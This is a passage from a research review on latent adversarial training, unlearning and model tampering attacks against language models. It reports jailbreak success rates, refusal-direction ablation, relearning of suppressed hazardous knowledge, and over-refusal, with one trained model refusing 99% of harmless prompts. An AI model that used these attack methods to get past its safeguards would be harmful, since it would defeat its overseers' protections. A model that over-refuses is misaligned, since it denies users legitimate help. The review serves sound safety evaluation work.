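| Request rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search, first method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Token search, second method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues plus token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to rewritten requests, and adding the perturbations reversed this. The model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The model also complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in a style similar to the harmful ones, so it hadn't become generally unwilling to answer.

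On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains on adversarial text. Their method used 9 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much. Their method still resisted the attacks at least as well as R2D2 did.

However, most of this advantage doesn't depend on perturbing hidden layers. A version that perturbed only the embeddings also took 9 units, and no attack succeeded against it more than 4.3% of the time. Perturbing hidden layers as well could therefore have lowered any attack's success rate by at most 4.3 percentage points. The comparison is good evidence for using continuous perturbations rather than text searches, but not for perturbing deeper layers rather than embeddings.

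Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others. Some ordinary rewordings of harmful requests still worked after LAT. In manual testing, the researchers found that Llama-3 with LAT answered a harmful question presented as curiosity about a school history lesson.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget unwanted knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent perturbations during training to bring that knowledge back, so that the model had to learn to suppress it even when perturbed.

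In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat was trained to forget Harry Potter, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT). When the prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after unlearning without LAT, and 0.039 after unlearning with LAT. LAT also lowered the score when the questions were in Spanish or inside a jailbreak, although training had included neither.

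In another experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B on documents to make it forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then tested it on multiple-choice questions. They also tried to restore the knowledge by training the model up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, this closed 74.7% of the accuracy gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had.

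These percentages make LAT's resistance to relearning look better than it was, because LAT also made the gap larger. With an unlearning method called RMU, relearning raised the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 35.0% without LAT and from 24.4% to 31.0% with it. The gain was 6.6 points in both cases, but it closed 45% of the first gap and only 35% of the second. In biology, with another method called gradient ascent, relearning gained 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 with it. The LAT models still ended with lower scores, but in these cases the reason was that they had started lower, not that they relearned less. (A later benchmark, covered in the next section, tests LAT alongside other unlearning methods.)

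### Better judgement or more refusals

A low rate of harmful replies can mean that a model recognizes harmful requests or that it refuses almost anything suspicious. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between the two using 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them before training and 99% after targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) on harmful requests.

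Their own method applies LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". A program perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers to make the model agree with each statement, and the model is trained to disagree anyway. The statements never mention harmful requests, yet attacks on Qwen3-8B almost stopped working after 30 training steps. The trained model refused 66% of the harmless prompts, far fewer than with standard LAT but more than before training.

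To check whether the content of the statements mattered, the researchers also shuffled the answers, reversed them, or used statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. These versions could also lower the rate of harmful replies, but only with severe damage to general ability. Among models that had all reached a 5% success rate for harmful requests, the one trained on the original data kept at least 19% more of its general ability than the others. Relevant training data therefore gives a better result, but part of the safety gain can evidently come from general disruption.

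The results on Mistral-7B-Instruct support the same conclusion. After eight steps, plain harmful requests still worked 33% of the time, and requests rewritten by another model worked 17% or 25% of the time, depending on the method. Requests with an optimized string of tokens at the end worked at most 3% of the time. These strings are meant to make requests more likely to work, so the model may have learned to refuse odd-looking text instead of harmful content.

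Larger perturbation bounds gave lower attack success, but the improvement levelled off above a bound of about 1. This may be because 16 small steps never reach a larger bound, as suggested earlier for Assogba and colleagues' settings.

### Comparison with a sparse-autoencoder defence

Assogba and colleagues compared LAT with a defence based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, most of them inactive. They recorded which features changed when a harmful request appeared inside a jailbreak instead of on its own. Their defence adds a vector to the hidden state to push those features back. This vector is based on changes that real prompts caused, whereas LAT's perturbations are found by optimization.

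The table gives scores out of 100 for safety and usefulness. For the sparse-autoencoder defence, it shows the safest setting that reduced each measure of usefulness by at most 10 points.

| Model | Original safety | Original usefulness | LAT safety | LAT usefulness | Autoencoder safety | Autoencoder usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 74.2 | 91.3 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
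| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 84.4 | 99.3 | 60.8 | 70.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 84.2 | 99.8 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 84.7 | 79.5 | 83.1 | 70.4 | 79.5 |

LAT was safer on all four models, but it was more useful only on Qwen2.5-7B and less useful on the other three. Llama-3.1-8B's near-perfect safety score is misleading because garbled replies count as safe, and the fluency of its replies to harmful requests fell from 99.8 to 31.6. Its score for following ordinary instructions also fell, from 84.5 to 17.4.

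The autoencoder defence can be made stronger without retraining. Assogba and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1-8B it could reach about the same safety as LAT with much less loss of usefulness. However, its strongest settings damaged every model at least as badly as LAT did. LAT had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Why embedding perturbations help against text attacks

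Training with embedding perturbations, also called continuous adversarial training, protects models against attacks made of ordinary tokens. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model.

Their model is a transformer with linear attention and an embedding matrix. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, y = w·x, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. During training, an adversary perturbs the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, the adversary instead changes the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the resulting error is at most

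O((1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger ε in training lowers the first term, and with it the guaranteed limit on errors caused by altered inputs.

A version with single numbers shows where the protection comes from. Let the embedding multiply each input by c, and let the prompt be long. If the inputs have variance 1, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model reduces to

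prediction ≈ w × x × c² / (c² + ε²).

With c = 1 and no perturbations, the prediction is correct. With ε = 1 it is half the correct value, and with ε = 3 it is a tenth. An attack on the examples can shift the estimate of w, but the model shrinks that shift by the same factor. With a very large ε, the model predicts zero for every prompt, so no attack can affect it. The constant term in the bound allows this kind of error.

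In this model, robustness therefore comes from responding less to the prompt, as the smoothing explanation predicts. The bound also treats the singular values as fixed, although training can change them. Training can reduce the loss under perturbation by enlarging c. With c = 10 and ε = 1, the prediction is 99% of the correct value and the protection has almost vanished.

Fu and Wang also trained six real models with embedding perturbations. The table gives the success rates of a token-search attack and of requests rewritten by another model. The win-rate compares each model's ordinary answers with those of an older OpenAI model on quality.

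| Model | Token search, before and after | Rewritten request, before and after | Win-rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1 → 77.1 |
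| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0 → 41.8 |

Both attacks became less effective on every model, but every model's ordinary answers also got worse, sometimes drastically. The two models whose answers worsened least, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, remained the most vulnerable to both attacks.

The bound suggests keeping the singular values close together, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. This raised Vicuna's win-rate to 65.1 and Mistral's to 29.1, but lowered Llama-3.1's to 29.7. They also reduced the weight of the adversarial part of training from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain why some models kept more of their quality. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect in tests on two models.

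### Cheaper training and a test of direction

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to reduce the computation LAT needs for language models used as classifiers. In one test, the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and an attacker searched for tokens to add at the end. The table gives the attack's success rate and, in brackets, the number of operations per training step, in trillions.

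| Model | No defence | Adversarial text | Embedding perturbations | LAT | Cheaper LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% (3,750) | 8% (185) | 2% (167) | 15% (140) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 35% (331) | 35% (76) | 10% (66) | 26% (39) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% (162) | 19% (32) | 14% (29) | 33% (20) |

LAT produced the most robust version of all three models. But it updated every weight, while training with embedding perturbations updated only a small set of added weights, up to about 1% of the model's total, so the difference in robustness may not come from where the perturbations were applied. Training on adversarial text took 5 to 22 times as much computation as LAT, a much smaller ratio than in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment.

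To save computation, the lighter version keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction, which changes the hidden state only within a small subspace. The correction has to cover many positions because attention can carry the effect of an altered token past a single protected position. On Pythia-1.4B, the attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token and 26% when it applied to the last 20.

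The second change reduces computation by searching for perturbations in a smaller copy of the model, then using them to train the full one. He and colleagues made the copy by removing a quarter of the MLP neurons. They kept those with the largest product of activation and gradient, on the theory that these form the circuits that matter most for the attack. Together, the two changes cut computation by 29.6% on average.

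The way the researchers chose neurons also tests the smoothing explanation. On Pythia-1.4B, perturbations from the carefully pruned copy reduced the attack's success rate to 33%. When the researchers removed the same number of neurons at random, the rate was 95%, barely below the 97% for an undefended model. Both searches used the same procedure, but only the carefully pruned copy's gradients still pointed in directions that were harmful to the full model. Protecting the model therefore depended on the direction of the perturbation. This is stronger evidence than the text results of Casper and colleagues, though it comes from one small model, one dataset and one attack. It also doesn't rule out that training works by flattening the loss in harmful directions.

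### How training changes refusal inside the model

Researchers can also examine how training changes the hidden states. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama-2-7b-chat with versions trained under embedding perturbations and under LAT at layer 4. They subtracted the hidden states of harmless requests from those of harmful ones, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

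In the LAT model, the first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the model with embedding perturbations. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but it concentrated refusal in fewer.

They then attacked each model by removing its refusal direction r, a vector of length 1, from the hidden state x at every layer and position:

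x′ = x − r(r·x).

After this attack, the model trained on embedding perturbations still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The LAT model was clearly weaker than the embedding-trained model, but with 520 requests, the difference between it and the original model could be due to chance. The direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models.

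LAT trained the model to withstand small perturbations at one layer, but this did not protect it against a different change to its hidden states. The study did not include a model trained under random perturbations, so it can't show whether the adversarial directions caused refusal to become more concentrated. It also tested only an attack that requires access to the weights.

None of these experiments measured whether a model answers a harmless question consistently when the wording changes. Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, described earlier, did, but its gains on the worst wordings were too small to be conclusive. The evidence that training on perturbations carries over to real inputs therefore comes mainly from backdoors and harmful requests. A model can improve its score on these by refusing more, because a refusal is usually the right answer, but refusing to answer the question about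 ibuprofen and warfarin would be another failure.

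## Do latent perturbations predict input failures across many models?

Training experiments show only indirectly whether latent perturbations are related to failures on real inputs. Researchers can check more directly by attacking many models with both latent perturbations and altered text. If the models that fail under one also fail under the other, a tester can use latent perturbations to estimate the danger from text attacks that nobody has tried yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attack on 65 models trained to forget a subject and on nine other models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests.

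### 65 models and eleven attacks

All 65 models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to unlearn potentially dangerous knowledge of biology. The researchers used eight unlearning methods and saved the model at eight evenly spaced points in each training run, which gave 64 models. The 65th was published by the inventors of one of the methods. A multiple-choice test measured how much of the knowledge remained. Guessing scores 25% on this test, and the original model scored 70%. An attack's success is the number of percentage points it adds to the score.

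Five of the attacks change the text:

- GCG and an older method, AutoPrompt, use gradients to search for tokens to add.
- A third search adds tokens that the model itself finds probable.
- Another language model writes an addition to the prompt and revises it several times.
- The researchers wrote one prompt by hand.

The other six, which they call model tampering attacks, change activations or weights:

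- Two attacks perturb either the embeddings or the hidden states at layer 5, within a norm bound.
- Pruning sets the least important 15% of the weights to zero.
- Benign fine-tuning trains the model briefly on encyclopedia text.
- Two adversarial fine-tuning attacks train it briefly on biology text, updating either all the weights or a small added set.

The embedding and latent attacks act only on the line of instructions that comes before every test question.

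### One perturbation for every question

If the search allowed a different perturbation for each question, it could use answer forcing, which pushes the model towards the letter of the correct answer. The score would then rise to 100% even in a model that had not been trained on any biology. Fort's experiments suggest that this would be easy, because a single vector can determine many tokens and a multiple-choice answer is only one token.

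Che and colleagues prevented this by requiring each attack to use the same perturbation for all questions. They searched for the perturbation using 64 questions, about 5% of the test. The answers to those 64 amount to only 128 bits, so the perturbation could in principle store them, but it can't store the answers to the other 1,200 or so questions, which the search never used. A perturbation that merely made the model prefer the letter B would score about 25% on the unused questions. A score well above that means the knowledge must have been in the model's weights.

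Fine-tuning raises a similar worry, because the training text might teach the model the answers. But a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology text raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and so few passages could hardly teach the model that much.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that soft-token attacks can't reliably show whether a model has forgotten something. These attacks optimize extra embedding vectors, and they can make a model output almost any text. This objection is strong when the vectors are optimized to produce one particular answer, and much weaker when the same vectors have to work on questions that weren't used to optimize them.

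This safeguard works because a model can't give hundreds of right answers by accident. It protects much less in a search for wrong answers, because one perturbation can easily damage the answers to every question, including new ones. A tester looking for bad advice about warfarin would still need the controls described earlier, such as random perturbations of the same length.

### How well each attack predicted the best input attack

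For each model, Che and colleagues compared each tampering attack with the best of the five input attacks. They plotted the results, and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, lists the correlations and the percentage of models on which each tampering attack did better. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of models out of 65, and the one for adversarial fine-tuning matches the paper's own count.

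| Tampering attack | Correlation with the best input attack | Models on which it did at least as well | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | 0.58 | 35 of 65 | 600 | 600 |
| Latent perturbation | 0.66 | 47 of 65 | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 13 of 65 | 224 | 0 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 33 of 65 | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | −0.16 | 64 of 65 | 1–16 | 1–16 |

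Latent perturbations therefore help predict how well text attacks will work. A correlation of 0.66 means that they account for about 44% of the variation in the success of the best input attack. For a tester with a new model, knowing how well the latent attack worked is a modest help, reducing the typical error in predicting the best input attack's success by about a quarter. Knowing the result of pruning reduces that error by roughly half.

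Surprisingly, pruning and benign fine-tuning predicted better, even though neither searches for a failure. This may be because some unlearning methods suppress knowledge so weakly that almost any disturbance, including an odd prompt, releases part of it. If so, a latent attack might predict input failures mainly because it disturbs the model, whatever direction the search finds. Random perturbations of the same length would test this, but the eleven attacks did not include them.

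The correlation is also less certain than 65 models would suggest. Eight checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, and Che and colleagues warn that their data points aren't independent. If all 65 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.66 would put the true value between about 0.50 and 0.78. With only eight independent models, one for each method, the range would be from slightly below zero to 0.93. The actual uncertainty is probably between these two cases.

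At the best checkpoint for five of the eight methods, the strongest input attack raised the score by only 1 or 2 points. Picking the best of five attacks on a test of this size could produce a gain that small by chance. The correlation must therefore come largely from the other three methods and from checkpoints where unlearning was incomplete.

Measuring every attack's gain from the same starting score could also create a false correlation. If a model happens to score low before the attacks, every attack seems to gain more. This can't be the main explanation, because it would affect adversarial fine-tuning just as much, and the correlation there is slightly negative.

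Even a perfect correlation across models would be weak evidence about any individual failure. Models with more latent failures would also have more input failures, but within a single model the latent attack might still restore the answers to one set of questions and the text attack to another.

### What the attacks cost

GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and up to 50 backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, the latent attack took the equivalent of 1,200 forward passes, so GCG used 4 to 21 times as much compute. AutoPrompt took half as many forward passes as GCG, and the attack that used another language model took 1,920. But the search for probable tokens took 630 forward passes and no backward passes, about half the compute of the latent attack. Che and colleagues caution that text length varied between attacks, so these ratios are approximate.

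Fine-tuning took far less compute than any of these searches. The paper reports 16 steps or fewer, and although its list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps, even those are far below 600.

The latent attack appears to take less compute when measured per question. The program needs only one search for each model, so 1,200 forward passes spread over 1,200 questions come to about one per question. The separate 16-step search described earlier takes the equivalent of about 24 forward passes per question.

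### Predicting an attack and exceeding it

A latent attack can predict how vulnerable models are to input attacks even if it is weaker than those attacks. Suppose the best input attack recovers 2, 5 and 10 points of forgotten knowledge on three models. A latent attack that recovers 1, 2.5 and 5 points ranks the models correctly, though it understates the danger for each one. One that recovers 40, 38 and 41 points never understates the danger, but its results barely differ between models.

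Pruning resembles the attack that ranks the models well. On average, it was only 0.17 times as strong as the best input attack, according to OwnYourAI. Adversarial fine-tuning resembles the attack that never understates the danger, since it did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Evaluators can therefore use fine-tuning for a cautious estimate, which will err towards overestimating the model's vulnerability. The paper's introduction mistakenly says that it overestimates robustness. Casper (2025) explains it correctly in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the paper.

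The latent attack falls between the two. It was a worse predictor than pruning, and an input attack recovered more than the latent attack did on 18 of the 65 models.

Those 18 models don't refute the relaxation argument, by which a large enough set of hidden states covers every input failure, because the latent attack searched only a small part of such a set. The argument allows a different perturbation for each question, but this attack had to use the same one for all of them. It could change only the hidden states of the opening line, at one layer and within a norm bound, while some text attacks added tokens elsewhere. For example, the search for probable tokens put them between the question and the answer choices. The resulting hidden states may have been outside the set that the latent attack could reach. Gradient search may also have missed failures within that set. The comparison also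 matched a single latent attack against the best of five input attacks.

The choice of layer 5 may also have suited some unlearning methods better than others. RMU changes the weights of layers 5 to 7, while another method works mainly through layers 10 and 20. A latent attack at several layers might have ranked the 65 models differently.

No comparable argument applies to fine-tuning, because it changes the model's weights instead of searching its hidden states. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the text attacks on 64 of 65 models, but this may not hold for other models or other attacks. Each text attack also had to work on every question, and the researchers weakened one of them to meet this requirement. In its original form, that attack uses another language model to write a new prompt for each request. An attacker who tailors the text to each question might recover more.

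### What three components mean

The 65 models and 11 attacks give a table of 715 results. Che and colleagues analysed it with principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can approximate every row. Each pattern is a list of 11 numbers, one per attack. To describe a model, one then gives the amount of each pattern it contains in place of its 11 separate results. Three patterns account for 89% of the variation between models. (The analysis gave more weight to models with better unlearning.)

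The researchers call this a low-dimensional "robustness subspace". The subspace describes attack results, so it doesn't mean that the models' weaknesses lie along three directions in their hidden states. Casper interprets the finding as evidence that the attacks exploit some of the same mechanisms. If the results of 11 attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three patterns would explain only 27% of the variation.

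But the results probably didn't vary equally. At most of the best checkpoints, the strongest tampering attack raised the score by 30 to 47 points, while input attacks usually raised it by much less. The paper describes centring the results but not rescaling each attack to the same spread, so attacks with widely varying gains count for more. If the results of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points and those of the other nine had a standard deviation of 3, the total variance would be 2 × 225 + 9 × 9 = 531. Even if all 11 attacks were unrelated, three patterns could explain 225 + 225 + 9 = 459 of it, or 86%. Without the spreads, the 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of shared mechanisms. The largest pattern separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others, as expected if they account for most of the variance.

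The correlations between individual attacks are more informative, because they don't depend on the spreads. Input attacks correlate with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so they seem to exploit much the same weaknesses. Tampering attacks generally have lower and more varied correlations, both with each other and with input attacks.

These correlations also help show whether a tester who already has text attacks needs the others. Che and colleagues fitted linear models to predict the worst result of any input attack from the results of four attacks. Choosing those four from all the attacks, instead of from text attacks alone, raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. Of the five best sets of three attacks, two included the embedding perturbation and none included the latent one. Adding tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average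 input attack.

### Unfamiliar attacks and tests

GCG and AutoPrompt are similar, so predicting one from the other is little evidence that a new kind of attack can be predicted. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore contributed a private text attack that their co-authors couldn't see. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and the researchers name only pruning and benign fine-tuning as still clearly related to its success. Adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

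The institute also supplied a different test of biology knowledge. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64, so Che and colleagues removed the part of the new score that the old one could predict, then tried to predict the rest from the success of tampering attacks on the original test. The correlations were weak except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. They conclude that tampering attacks can help predict the results of unfamiliar attacks, but not necessarily results on unfamiliar tasks. Since the relationship weakened between two tests of the same subject, a tester has little reason to assume that it extends to inconsistent answers.

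The second set of experiments used nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Seven had extra training to refuse harmful requests, one was the original model, and one had been trained to comply with any request. The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of input attacks. But with nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the experiments could have missed a relationship as strong as the one in the unlearning experiment. Fine-tuning did better than the best input attack on every model except the one trained to comply.

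They also tried Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads its requests over several turns of conversation. The success of tampering attacks correlated well with Cascade's but generally didn't exceed it, so they were useful for predicting the success of this stronger attack but no longer gave a cautious estimate of it.

### Worse unlearning with LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues had found that latent adversarial training (LAT) improved unlearning, but the results of Che and colleagues suggest the opposite. The table shows the best checkpoint for each method.

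| Method | Effect of training | Score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the subject but not on other text | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs hidden states on the subject | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | Does the same under latent perturbations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
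| RepNoise | Makes hidden states on the subject resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Makes the model imitate one without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns hidden states on the subject in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | Prepares the model for a simulated fine-tuning attack | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes directions that matter most for the subject | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

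TAR seems to resist tampering best, but its model could barely write fluent text.

RMU with LAT scored higher than RMU alone at every stage, so it had forgotten less. But the attacks raised both models' scores by almost the same amount. The best input attack added 7 points with LAT and 8 without it, and the best tampering attack added 32 with LAT and 31 without it. LAT therefore didn't make the model easier to attack, and the difference in scores was there before any attack. In one case in the earlier study, retraining also restored equal amounts of knowledge with and without LAT. The two studies disagree mainly about whether LAT makes a model forget more in the first place.

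One reason may be the choice of checkpoints. The researchers picked the one with the highest unlearning score:

(drop in biology score − drop in general ability) ÷ (original biology score − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average of three tests. With RMU alone, the biology score fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, so the unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45 = 0.84. With LAT, they fell by 0.38 and 0.05, which gives 0.73.

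Under this formula, a checkpoint scores higher for forgetting more before any attack, but not for resisting attacks. A LAT checkpoint that resisted attacks better could therefore have scored lower than one that kept slightly more general ability. Comparing checkpoints with the same general ability, or with the same score before the attack, would be fairer. Other researchers can do this because Che and colleagues published the 64 models they trained and the full results.

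Differences in training may matter too. Sheshadri and colleagues used another model, Zephyr-7B. Che and colleagues list the same layers, learning rate and batch size for RMU with and without LAT. Since LAT makes the task harder, the same amount of training may remove less of the knowledge. The 6-point gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions, but another training run could change it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that flawed evaluations of safeguards can lead to wrong conclusions, and this comparison could be misleading in either direction.

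Casper, who worked on both studies, says that LAT helped but didn't solve the problem as he had hoped.

### Other models and current practice

All the models in this experiment descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Their shared origin made perturbations easier to compare. An experiment with models from different families would have to scale each norm bound to the length of the model's hidden vectors.

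*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives another reason for caution about other models. It tested three groups of language models with hidden vectors of equal size. The researchers optimized a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed before the input, to make one model comply with harmful requests, then used it on the others in the group. The soft prompt failed on the other models, although text attacks often transfer. A text attack may exploit something that many models learned from similar data, while an optimized vector depends on how one model arranges its hidden states. This is consistent with the correlation, since Che and colleagues ran a new search for each model, but it means that a tester can't reuse a perturbation found on another model.

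*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and extended the experiments to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. It used nine attacks, eight kinds of fine-tuning and one embedding attack, and measured how far each could make a model comply with harmful requests. It counted only attack settings that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less. All 21 models, including a version of Llama-3-8B trained with LAT, were vulnerable to at least one attack. The strongest attack was usually a form of fine-tuning on jailbreaks. Since none of the nine attacks changes the text of a prompt, these results don't show whether embedding perturbations predict input failures in larger models.

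Latent perturbations thus have a role in evaluation, though a smaller one than fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists attacks on embeddings among current tests of whether a model has really forgotten something. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) uses only fine-tuning and tracks the model's behaviour throughout. Casper recommends fine-tuning even for evaluating models that the public can use only through text, because it brings out harmful abilities at least as well as other methods.

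That advice doesn't carry over to inconsistent answers. Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that is normally missing from a model's answers, but if a model warns one user about combining ibuprofen and warfarin and not another, the warning already reveals that knowledge. The tester needs to find out which wordings lead the model to omit the warning. Fine-tuning would change the model being tested, whereas a latent perturbation leaves its weights unchanged. To test whether latent perturbations predict inconsistency, researchers could measure how often each of many models gives contradictory answers to checked paraphrases, then compare those rates with the success rates of latent and random perturbations on the same questions.
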